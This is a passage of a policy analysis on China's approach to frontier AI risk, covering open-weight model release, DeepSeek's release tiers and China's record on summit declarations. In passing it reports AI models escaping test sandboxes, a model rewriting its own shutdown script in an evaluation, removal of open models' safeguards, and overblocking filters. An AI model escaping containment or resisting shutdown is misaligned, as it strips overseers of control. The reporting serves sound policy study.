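These precedents show that China does not treat sovereignty as an absolute bar to international oversight. States also exercise sovereignty when they sign a treaty and accept its obligations. The white paper supports this reading by arguing that rules made with every country's participation will rest on "solid legal ground" and by pledging to safeguard the non-proliferation regimes. China is likely to object much more strongly to checks that a few Western governments design or that apply only to Chinese companies. But the 2021 refusal suggests that, even under equal rules, inspections after an accident would be harder to obtain than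 routine ones.

### Liao Fan's proposal and the Foreign Ministry's answer

In September 2026, Liao Fan, who heads the world economics and politics institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in the state-run Guangming Daily that countries should explore cooperative mechanisms inspired by nuclear non-proliferation to monitor AI misuse and share information about it. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) summarised the article under a headline in which "Beijing demands" UN controls, but Liao was making the proposal as a scholar.

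Liao wanted rules centred on the UN, and asked China and the United States to set clear red lines and keep communication open. Liao also urged regulators not to expand national security so far that it restricts other countries' right to develop. The proposed monitoring would cover terrorists and criminals who use open models or commercial services to launch cyberattacks or make dangerous materials. Liao's examples of the technology's internal flaws, such as hallucinations and bias, are milder than TC260's, and the summary does not mention loss of control or inspections.

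The comparison with nuclear weapons is awkward for Chinese diplomacy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world into five states that may have nuclear weapons and others that may not, which is hard to reconcile with equal rights to develop AI. Nuclear non-proliferation also relies on export controls. China has belonged since 2004 to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict sales of nuclear equipment, so it already accepts that suppliers may withhold technology for safety. It could argue that the group enforces a treaty with nearly universal membership, while the United States decides on chip controls largely by itself. That difference matters for who should set controls, but it doesn't show that controls are always illegitimate.

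The Foreign Ministry was vaguer. In a 15 September statement responding to American warnings about AI, Guo called for "true multilateralism" and for all countries to build a framework on "broad-based consensus", Free Press Journal reported. He did not say what the framework would require of developers or who would check compliance. The two UN bodies that the 2025 plan supports cannot set requirements or check compliance in their current form, since the scientific panel assesses evidence and the Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion. An inspectorate would need staff, laboratories and money, and Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) found that the white paper balanced global ambitions against financial restraint.

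The United States has not offered to open its laboratories to UN inspectors either. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW. Beijing presented its low-cost open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. Inspectors would have much less control over such models, because anyone can download them and run them anywhere.

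## Open-source AI and the risks of releasing advanced models

Since 2023, China has encouraged other countries to share AI as downloadable models, the form that inspectors would find hardest to oversee. Most of China's leading developers release their own models this way.

### What a developer publishes

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private. People use those models through a website or a programming interface, so the company can filter requests, log them and close an abuser's account. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy without the developer's knowledge or train it further on new examples.

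Nobody can undo the release of an open-source model. The developer can delete the model from its own site, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using and sharing it. If the developer later discovers that the model helps people make nerve agents, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

The filters on the company's servers do not come with the weights. The downloaded model may still refuse harmful requests because it was trained to, but further training can undo this. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers tested 21 popular open-weight models and could tamper with the safeguards of every one. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards.

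An open-weight release provides less than a full open-source release. Programmers can read open-source software and rebuild it from its code. To rebuild a model, they would need its training code and a good account of its training data, which most companies keep private. In everyday use, the Chinese word 开源 (*kaiyuan*, "open source") covers both kinds of release. The difference matters for safety because the weights are enough to misuse a model, but an inspector looking for hidden flaws would often want the training data as well.

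### What the international texts promote

China has promoted open source in three of its main texts, with very different amounts of safety language beside it.

| Text | Promotion of open source | Safety condition beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms" | None, beyond a wish for AI's "sound development" |
| Action Plan, 2025 | International open-source communities and "secure and reliable" platforms | Technical safety guidelines for the communities; free flow only of "non-sensitive" resources |
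| Xi, July 2026 | "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" | None in the same point |

The 2023 sentence comes from the Initiative's paragraph on every country's equal right to develop AI. In the next sentences, the Initiative opposes exclusive groups and supply cut-offs, so it treats open source there as a matter of fairness between countries.

The 2025 plan contains the only real conditions, and both are vague. "Non-sensitive" (非敏感) implies that some technology is too sensitive to share, but the plan does not specify which technology or who decides. The "technical safety guidelines" (技术安全准则) could require tests for dangerous knowledge before release, but they could equally mean ordinary software security, such as scanning shared files for malicious code. The plan's separate point on safety governance has no special provision for models that anyone can download.

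Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, places open source under its point on innovation and growth rather than its point on safety. Xi's demand that AI remain "always under human control" covers both open and closed models, but the speech does not connect the two points. The WAICO agreement, which is a treaty, also lists encouraging open-source work among the organisation's functions.

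### From remedy to risk in the domestic Framework

TC260 has changed its treatment of open source more than China's diplomats have. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the committee recommended open-source technology as a supply-chain security measure, in nearly the same words as the Initiative, because a country with several sources of AI is harder to cut off. It also warned that flaws in a foundation model pass to the products that other companies build on it, but this warning covers accidental defects in both open and closed models, not the deliberate removal of safeguards.

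The second version of the framework, released in September 2025, also treated open source as a source of danger. Sheehan and Singer named abuse of open-source models and loss of control as two concerns that had grown. The Carnegie Endowment article attributes the revision partly to the worldwide spread of open-source models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that small open models had lowered the barriers to entry. Small models can run on cheap hardware, so many more people, including criminals, can use them.

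In the third version, of September 2026, TC260 listed the weaknesses of open and closed models in a single entry on unreliable safety mechanisms. People may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot update or repair all the copies. The safeguards of closed models are opaque to auditors, users cannot adjust them, and they often fail to account for the context of a question.

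The entry treats both sets of faults even-handedly, but those of open models are more serious for frontier risk. An opaque filter that blocks a legitimate user causes a nuisance or, in an emergency, real harm, but its maker can correct it the same day. A dangerous model that is already on thousands of private machines remains a danger because its developer cannot recall the copies.

TC260's plans for open models are less clear. China Daily's interview with the law professor Wen Yuheng mentions stronger management of "open-source ecosystem safety". The red lines on downloading and use that the interviewer mentions in the version 华侨网 printed apply to whoever downloads a model, not to the developer who releases it. They can restrain a Shanghai bank that downloads a model for its call centre, but not a criminal abroad. Under the committee's standards, outside evaluation bodies and security researchers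 would also test and audit open models, according to The Straits Times, but an audit after release can only warn people.

### The case for openness

Supporters make three main claims. Outsiders can inspect an open model, defenders can use it freely, and poorer countries can afford it.

Publishing a model's weights lets any laboratory test it without the company's permission or filters. This makes inspection easier, but only to a degree, because nobody can read the weights like a program to see what the model will do. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says such models bring more transparency, wider testing by outsiders and less market concentration, but also pose unique risks.

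The best evidence for the defence claim is Hugging Face's use of the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 against the escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, described the response to the UN Security Council on 23 September. His staff had first tried closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Someone analysing an attack has to show the model malicious code and ask how it works, which an attacker would also do. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the incident to criticise laboratories that present open models as dangerous and their own guarded models as protective.

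The case is weaker evidence for open weights than Delangue's supporters suggest. The obstacle was a filter that could not distinguish investigators from intruders, and a closed developer could remove it for security teams whose identity it had checked. But security teams would have to arrange this in advance with a company that may be on another continent or may itself be the source of the attack, as OpenAI was here. With an open model, the victim can investigate without anyone's permission and keep its logs, which may contain passwords and customer data, on its own machines.

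The access argument is partly about price. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese open models are popular in many developing countries because they offer a good balance of cost and performance. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face and noted that Chinese laboratories charge far less than foreign competitors.

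The permanence of open models matters as much as their price. Fortune reported that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop giving anyone outside the United States access to its frontier models. No government could have taken away an open model that a foreign user had already downloaded. Safety researchers worry that nobody can recall released weights, but this is what a country afraid of being cut off wants most. The disagreement is hard to settle with a technical fix because a method for disabling released copies would also give the developer's government a means of coercion.

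### The case against releasing frontier models

The frontier-risk argument does not depend on open models being worse than closed ones. It rests on what happens after somebody discovers a danger.

Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, bypassed the UK AI Security Institute's test sandbox in August 2026. Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, so the finding came too late to influence the release. Moonshot could warn its users or improve the next version, but it could not restrict the copies that people already had.

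Closed models, including OpenAI's, have also broken out of test environments. In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected its agent escaping, and staff stopped the run. But someone running the open model K3 on rented servers may have no monitoring at all.

A test of a DeepSeek model gives an idea of how much the missing safeguards matter. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, in an evaluation DeepSeek commissioned, found the model trying to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them. Even the lower rate is concerning, and a laboratory shutdown test is simpler than real use. But both conditions used the same model, so the gap is a fair measure of the protection users lose when they run the weights without the provider's guardrails, unless they install other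 filters.

The misuse side of the argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards at little cost.
2. The developer cannot see who is misusing it, or stop them.
3. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a short time.
4. So a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will soon be available to everyone, without restrictions.

The third step has become stronger. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the lag at less than a year. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a later evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's models in capability, but far behind in safety. GLM-5.2 is the model that helped Hugging Face. Its weak refusals were presumably part of why it was useful there, and they would help an intruder in the same way.

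Supporters of openness can point out that closed models' safeguards fail too. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. This narrows the difference between open and closed models but does not remove it, because an attacker who tricks a closed model does so on the company's servers, where staff may notice and fix the fault for everyone at once.

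People still disagree about whether wide access favours defenders overall. After several leading AI companies signed a letter in support of open models in July 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he did not agree that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers" and thought the opposite at least as likely (Fortune, 2026). Amodei sells closed models and Delangue's company depends on open ones, so both have a commercial interest in the question. For cyberattacks, the short lag between closed and open models offers a practical compromise. If defenders get a strong model some months before its open equivalent appears, they can find and repair the worst software flaws in the meantime. A few months would help much less against biological weapons.

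Engineers also have no settled way to manage these risks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face, treats the task as a set of unsolved problems.

### Talk of limits in 2026

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce led meetings on the limits, which Alibaba and ByteDance attended, according to Fortune's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026). The discussions covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) stresses that the sources were anonymous and suggests that Beijing wanted powers over model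 releases similar to those Washington was using.

TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* summarises a Financial Times report that gave a more precise version of the idea, in which foreign users could not download the weights of the most advanced systems but could still use them online. In the DigiChina forum, Arcesati found it unclear whether the idea came from worry about alignment or fear of losing technology and know-how.

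The reported ban on downloads by foreigners fits a fear of losing technology better than a fear of losing control of AI. A government worried about loss of control would restrict downloads at home too, since a model can cause as much harm in China as abroad. Limiting the ban to foreigners protects a commercial and strategic lead. It would still have a safety benefit, because foreigners trying to misuse a model would have to use a Chinese company's servers, where staff could detect them. But that benefit would disappear as soon as someone in China sent the model file abroad.

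Limits would also hurt Chinese diplomacy. Semafor pointed out that they could make it harder for Beijing to present its open models as a development tool for lower-income countries. China's partners are alert to such restrictions. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

Trivium's Schaefer described two pressures on the companies themselves to keep their models closed. Frontier training is expensive and closed models are easier to charge for, and releasing models becomes riskier as they become more capable. Schaefer took Xi's encouragement of open source, ten days after the Reuters report, as a sign that China was not ready to abandon it, because open models offered China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

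No official statement since then has announced a retreat. On 27 July the Commerce Ministry, which was reportedly discussing limits, publicly defended Chinese companies against an American accusation about K3, the country's best-known open model. The accusation was that Moonshot had built K3 by distillation, that is, by training it on the answers of American models. TC260's Framework, which followed in September, is the latest detailed official statement on the risks. It lists the faults of open models without favoring closed ones.

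### DeepSeek's conditions for release

The firmest change has come from a company, DeepSeek, which published a summary of its policy on systemic risk on 3 December 2026. In it, DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights and stated for the first time when it would withhold them. The policy requires separate approval for online service and downloadable weights. Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the service's guardrails in four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), explains the three levels that follow from the results.

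| Level | Model's ability in a risk area | Consequence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open model | Release after normal assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier | Release only after an analysis against red lines |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier reference models | No release unless the analysis shows an adequate safety margin |

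The business reporter Liu Xiaojie writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) that DeepSeek's policy requires its ethics committee to approve any release at L2 or above. The policy's red lines come from the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, so a procedure proposed by scientists now shapes a leading developer's decisions.

The levels rate a model relative to its competitors. This makes some sense, because releasing a model weaker than one anybody can already download adds little danger. But unlike a fixed threshold, the standard loosens whenever another company carelessly releases a dangerous model. If a rival publishes a model that can guide a novice through making a toxin, a DeepSeek model with slightly less of that ability drops to L1 and escapes the red-line analysis.

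Outsiders also cannot check the L3 safety margin, because DeepSeek records it internally. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. Guancha noticed that DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by 4 December, leaving readers to rely on saved copies. DeepSeek may only be revising the policy, but its status is uncertain for now. Guancha adds that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release.

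### Whether China admits the tension abroad

The passages on open source in the Initiative, the 2025 plan and Xi's speech do not acknowledge that a developer loses control of a model by publishing it. The 2025 plan comes closest, since the word "non-sensitive" implies that openness should have a limit.

The omission is most awkward in the Initiative, which asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control and to build AI that others can monitor and trace. A company that also follows the advice on open source can do neither once others have downloaded its model. The two requests are compatible only if control passes to whoever runs the copy. The Chinese wording allows this, because "human control" does not specify which humans. TC260's third Framework likewise divides responsibility among developers, service providers and users. But under that reading, keeping AI under human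 control depends on the good judgment of everyone who downloads the model.

In the Initiative's defence, downloadable models were much weaker when it was issued in 2023, and the conflict was mostly theoretical. That defence no longer applied in July 2026, when Xi spoke the day after Moonshot released K3.

Unofficial Chinese writers discuss the problem openly. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report hosted by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes growing disputes about the value, risks and even the definition of open-source AI. It discusses how to respond to the safety risks and proposes an action initiative for "responsible" open-source AI. TC260's admission is official, and the document includes an English translation that foreign governments can read. But the document is a domestic guideline, and China has not asked other countries to act on it.

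China could admit the tension without giving up open source. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a European proposal, would make a model's openness depend on its demonstrated safety, and DeepSeek's levels follow the same principle. China could add one sentence to the existing texts asking developers to test their most capable models with safeguards removed before publishing the weights. Poorer countries would still get nearly every model they get now.

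## Which frontier-risk declarations China has signed

Governments have issued declarations at four AI summits. The official lists of signatories include China for Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), but not for Seoul (May 2024). At Bletchley Park, China agreed that developers of the most capable AI models have a special responsibility to test them. None of the declarations is a treaty, so signing one means only that a government put its name to a political statement.

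### Bletchley, November 2023

China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in these models' capabilities, and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that substantial risks may arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

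China's own proposals did not go as far. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had unveiled two weeks earlier, mentions neither catastrophe nor alignment. Arcesati found no clear sign of worry about alignment in Xi's speech of July 2026, although his government had accepted a sentence about it almost three years before. A government can accept wording that others propose without sharing the worry behind it, so the two are compatible, but foreign negotiators can still cite a phrase to which Beijing has agreed. MIRI lists the declaration among its promising signals from China, but it quotes two milder passages and omits those on catastrophe and alignment.

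The signatories were much vaguer about what to do. They said frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Governments resolved to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act". The declaration does not identify any capability as too dangerous to build or require anyone to stop development. Each country could classify risks according to its national circumstances, and the signatories welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. China had asked for much the same in the Initiative, so signing required no change in its policy.

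China's delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, said at the summit that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI. But the hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting, both at Bletchley and in Seoul, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. On the second day at Bletchley, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of AI companies to discuss safety testing. Although China had accepted the warning about frontier models, it is not on the list of participants in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

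Singer and colleagues argue that, by attending the Bletchley summit, senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one that ranked below economic growth.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted together, produced four documents, three from governments and one from companies:

- the Seoul Declaration, by leaders, on 21 May
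- the Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science, an annex to the leaders' declaration
- the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, by 16 companies, also on 21 May
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints all three government texts and lists the parties to each. Ten countries and the EU agreed to the leaders' declaration and its annex, the same governments that had taken part in the leaders' statement on testing at Bletchley. China was not invited to the session that adopted these two texts, so it could not have refused them.

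China might have objected to some of the wording anyway, since the leaders promised to "protect and promote democratic values". The declaration contains little on frontier risk beyond a mention of the companies' commitments. In the more practical Statement of Intent, the leaders supported cooperation between their national AI safety institutes, which could include sharing information about models' capabilities and monitoring safety incidents. China had no such institute at the time.

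The ministerial statement was the only government text from the Seoul summit open to China. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed it. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories, though it says Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and joined the safety discussions. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reported that China was present but not part of the agreement.

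The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives and companies in Seoul signed "ministerial and business statements". It is right about the business statement, but China does not appear in either official copy of the ministerial list. Brazil and Ireland, which had both signed at Bletchley, are missing too. A country's absence therefore does not prove that it was protesting, though China is the clearer case because its representatives were in the meeting.

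The ministers were much more specific than the Bletchley signatories. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself "without explicit human approval or permission". They also accepted a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed in their countries. They planned to work with companies and scientists to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

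Chinese specialists knew these dangers well, since the Beijing scientists' red lines of March 2024 and TC260's first Framework that September both cover self-replication. The ministers' description of loss of control is therefore unlikely to have kept China from signing. The plan for governments to agree on thresholds and the reference to outside evaluations were both new.

The British press release gives no reason for China's absence, and no Chinese official is known to have explained it publicly. China had agreed a joint declaration on AI with France earlier that month, so it was not avoiding the subject.

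### The companies' pledge

Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer now known abroad as Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the original 16. The commitments, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them, contain the firmest language to come out of Seoul. Each company promised to:

1. assess its frontier models for risk, including before release;
2. set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable;
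3. explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds;
4. in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies were also to publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit. The UK government pointed out that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined the promise not to develop or deploy.

Two more Chinese developers joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. MLex (2025) identified them as MiniMax, backed by Alibaba and Tencent, and 01.ai, which specialises in open-source models. With Nvidia and the American start-up Magic, they brought the total to 20.

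The Chinese signatories' follow-through has been poor. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. None of the three Chinese signatories is on the list, and neither are five other signatories, including IBM, Samsung and France's Mistral. Still, every American company that builds leading models had published something.

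The commitments also work less well for a Chinese company in one respect. They ask companies to set their thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and to align them with international agreements those governments have joined. The US was taking part in the ministers' planned work on thresholds, so OpenAI and Google could look to that work, but China, where Zhipu is based, had stayed out.

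Signing has also been a poor predictor of what Chinese developers do later. DeepSeek is not among the 20 signatories, yet its December 2026 policy does much of what the commitments require. Z.AI signed in 2024, but its GLM-5.2 model still lagged far behind American models in safety.

### Paris, February 2025

In Paris, China signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet while the United States and Britain did not, a reversal of the usual positions. China Daily (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories, and the French presidency's published list includes China.

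The statement's list of priorities begins with access to AI, to reduce digital divides, and continues with innovation, work, the environment and international cooperation. Safety appears in a list of desirable qualities, beside "inclusive", "open" and "ethical". In a short passage on trust, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, took note of the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on AI's risks to reliable information. The text does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or dangerous capabilities, and it contains none of the thresholds that the ministers in Seoul had hoped to discuss by then.

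Britain, which had started the summit series with a warning about catastrophe, said it did not sign the Paris statement because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. China's decision to sign and the British and American refusals are therefore weak evidence of how concerned each government was about frontier risk.

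Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing came closest to explaining why China signed. Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK (2025) reported that he told the summit China was willing to work with others to safeguard security and share its achievements in AI, to build "a community with a shared future for mankind". That phrase is standard in Chinese diplomacy and could apply to almost any text. China Daily quoted analysts who thought the American refusal to sign made China's own 2023 Initiative more relevant.

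More happened on frontier risk alongside the summit, where the China AI Safety and Development Association held its launch event, than in the summit's statement. Singer and colleagues see the launch as a sign that China is willing to discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, although it usually prefers to work through the UN. They also think the government backed the association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions.

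### New Delhi, February 2026

The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact was the first summit text since Bletchley that the United States, Britain and China all endorsed. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted it. The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text now has 92 entries, including China at number 15.

The declaration has seven themes, mostly about access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. The section closest to frontier risk is "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the participants noted that understanding "the potential security aspects" remains important and expressed support for voluntary measures led by industry. They also recognised a voluntary platform for sharing tools and benchmarks, which could in principle include tests for dangerous capabilities. The English text does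 not contain the words "safety" or "risk", or any mention of human control.

Much of the rest suits Chinese diplomacy. The participants pledged to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty", and they spoke favourably of open-source applications and cheaper access to AI for every country. But the list is so long and the promises so weak that a signature reveals little about any government's priorities.

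### The scientific report

Governments at Bletchley also asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Chinese experts have taken part in it throughout the period in which China signed some declarations but not others. The British government's list of the report's expert panel, updated in July 2025, names Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee.

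The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026. China is again among the countries that nominated panel members, but the United States, which had an official on the 2025 list, is not. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. The 18 industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but no Chinese company.

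Chinese experts contributed to the report, which covers frontier risk in more detail than any declaration, with full sections on loss of control and on biological and chemical risks. The report does not bind their government. Panel members give only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Britain planned to present it at the New Delhi summit, whose declaration included none of its warnings about loss of control.

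### Three explanations

The table sets out the government texts in order.

| Text | Date | Frontier-risk wording | China's position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm; "issues of control" | Signed | None specific; stressed equal rights to develop AI |
| Bletchley leaders' statement | Nov 2023 | Safety testing of frontier models | Not invited | Not applicable |
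| Seoul Declaration and annex | May 2024 | Notes company commitments; cooperation between safety institutes | Not invited | Not applicable |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Thresholds for severe risk; evading oversight; self-replication | Attended, did not sign | None known |
| Paris statement | Feb 2025 | None; praises Bletchley and Seoul | Signed | General wish to cooperate |
| New Delhi Declaration | Feb 2026 | None | Endorsed | None known |

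Whether its hosts treat it as an equal may explain some of China's decisions to sign, but not why it signed at Bletchley and not in Seoul. Both times, it was invited to the ministerial meeting and kept out of the leaders' session. The explanation does account for the two leaders' texts, which China had no chance to sign, and it fits Paris and New Delhi, where the same text was open to everyone.

This explanation could still hold because of the order of events. At Bletchley, ministers from all the countries agreed on their declaration on the first day, and the leaders then built on it without China. In Seoul, the leaders met first. The ministers wrote the next day that they wanted to implement priorities "discussed on day 1", so by signing, China would have endorsed an agenda from a meeting that had excluded it. A government that insists on equal participation might well have refused for that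 reason, but no Chinese official is known to have said so.

Another explanation is that China signs texts that do not mention thresholds. This fits all four texts China could have signed, because only the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which it declined, includes a plan for thresholds. China has also declined the more detailed texts from the summits on military AI. However, the explanation rests on the Seoul refusal alone, and that statement also added outside evaluations and cooperation between safety institutes, either of which could have been the reason China declined.

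If thresholds were the problem, Beijing may have been unwilling to let a group of mostly American allies help decide when a Chinese model is too dangerous. That would match its general view that rules on AI should come from the UN or a similarly broad body. Beijing probably did not object to the idea of thresholds, since TC260 suggested a registration threshold of its own four months later and a Chinese company had signed the industry pledge, which repeatedly refers to thresholds.

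The weakest explanation is that China prefers texts led by development themes. It fits Paris and New Delhi, but nearly everyone signed those texts and there was little in them to refuse. It does not fit the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed even though the text is mainly about safety. It also does not fit the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China did not sign. That statement gives innovation and inclusivity a section each and commits the ministers to help developing countries design and use AI. It covers development far more than the Bletchley Declaration does, so if this explanation were right, China should have found it easier to sign.

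China may have refused to sign in Seoul because of the thresholds, the order of the meetings, or both. Its decision on a statement that set thresholds, and that it had helped draft from the start, would show which mattered more, but governments have not tried this at a summit. China has signed both declarations since Seoul, neither of which mentions thresholds.

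## Safety language in joint statements with France, the UK, the US and others

A declaration with dozens of signatories gives little idea of which country wanted which sentence. A joint statement between China and a single partner is better evidence of what China accepts and what the partner asked for, because either side can refuse wording it dislikes.

These two-party texts are either joint statements or readouts. Both governments agree on every word of a joint statement. A readout is one government's own summary of a meeting, and the other may publish a different one. Officials may have discussed loss of control even if a readout leaves it out.

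### France, Russia and African governments

Xi and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance in Paris on 6 May 2024, between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They called for safe and trustworthy AI, and for rules that are flexible enough to suit a fast-moving technology but still protect personal data, users' rights and the rights of people whose works AI systems use. The French side probably proposed the last item, since French governments have long championed authors' rights.

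In the China-France declaration, the two presidents said in general terms that they wanted to reduce AI's risks, but they did not describe AI escaping its operators' control. Both governments had accepted the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on "issues of control" six months earlier, so repeating it would have required no new concession. Its absence suggests that neither side pressed for it. The most concrete follow-up was an exchange of invitations, with China joining the preparations for France's 2025 summit and France invited to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024.

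Ten days later, Xi and President Vladimir Putin signed a much longer statement in Beijing, with a short passage on AI. Russia welcomed China's 2023 Initiative, and the two sides agreed to consult regularly, cooperate on AI and open-source technology, and coordinate their positions when international bodies discuss AI rules. They listed safety, development and governance as subjects for exchange but did not name any dangerous capabilities. By endorsing the Initiative, Russia also endorsed its clause on human control and its opposition to technological monopolies.

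In September 2024 China and its African partners adopted a declaration at a summit in Beijing. It gave development and security equal weight, and called for narrowing the digital divide, managing risks jointly and giving the UN a leading role.

The content of each text suits the partner, with authors' rights for France, diplomatic coordination for Russia, and access for Africa. None of the three deals with frontier risk. But the Russian and African texts are weak evidence of China's attitude, because those governments had little reason to ask for such language. The evidence would be stronger if a partner that cared about frontier risk had failed to get it.

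### Britain

Britain started the AI safety summits and runs a government institute that tests frontier models. Chinese and British officials held a dialogue on AI in May 2025. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two sides supported practical cooperation to promote the "sound, safe, and orderly development of AI". They agreed to coordinate on global governance and carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. They also wanted to help developing countries.

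The points of agreement that China's ministry published are close to its usual themes, though the officials present could have discussed much more. China sent officials from its economic planning agency, its science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, which guides TC260's work on loss of control. Britain sent officials from its science department, the Cabinet Office and its trade department.

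The readout is China's account, so British officials may have raised frontier risk even though it isn't mentioned there. The British government's language had also changed. Three months earlier, it had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, just after declining to sign the Paris statement.

### The Geneva talks, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that government experts from the US and China should talk about AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments' accounts of these meetings are available.

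The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) describes the talks as being about "AI risk and safety". It says the meeting arose from the leaders' wish to address the risks of "advanced AI systems", and that the two sides discussed their approaches to managing those risks. The US also complained about misuse of AI, including by China.

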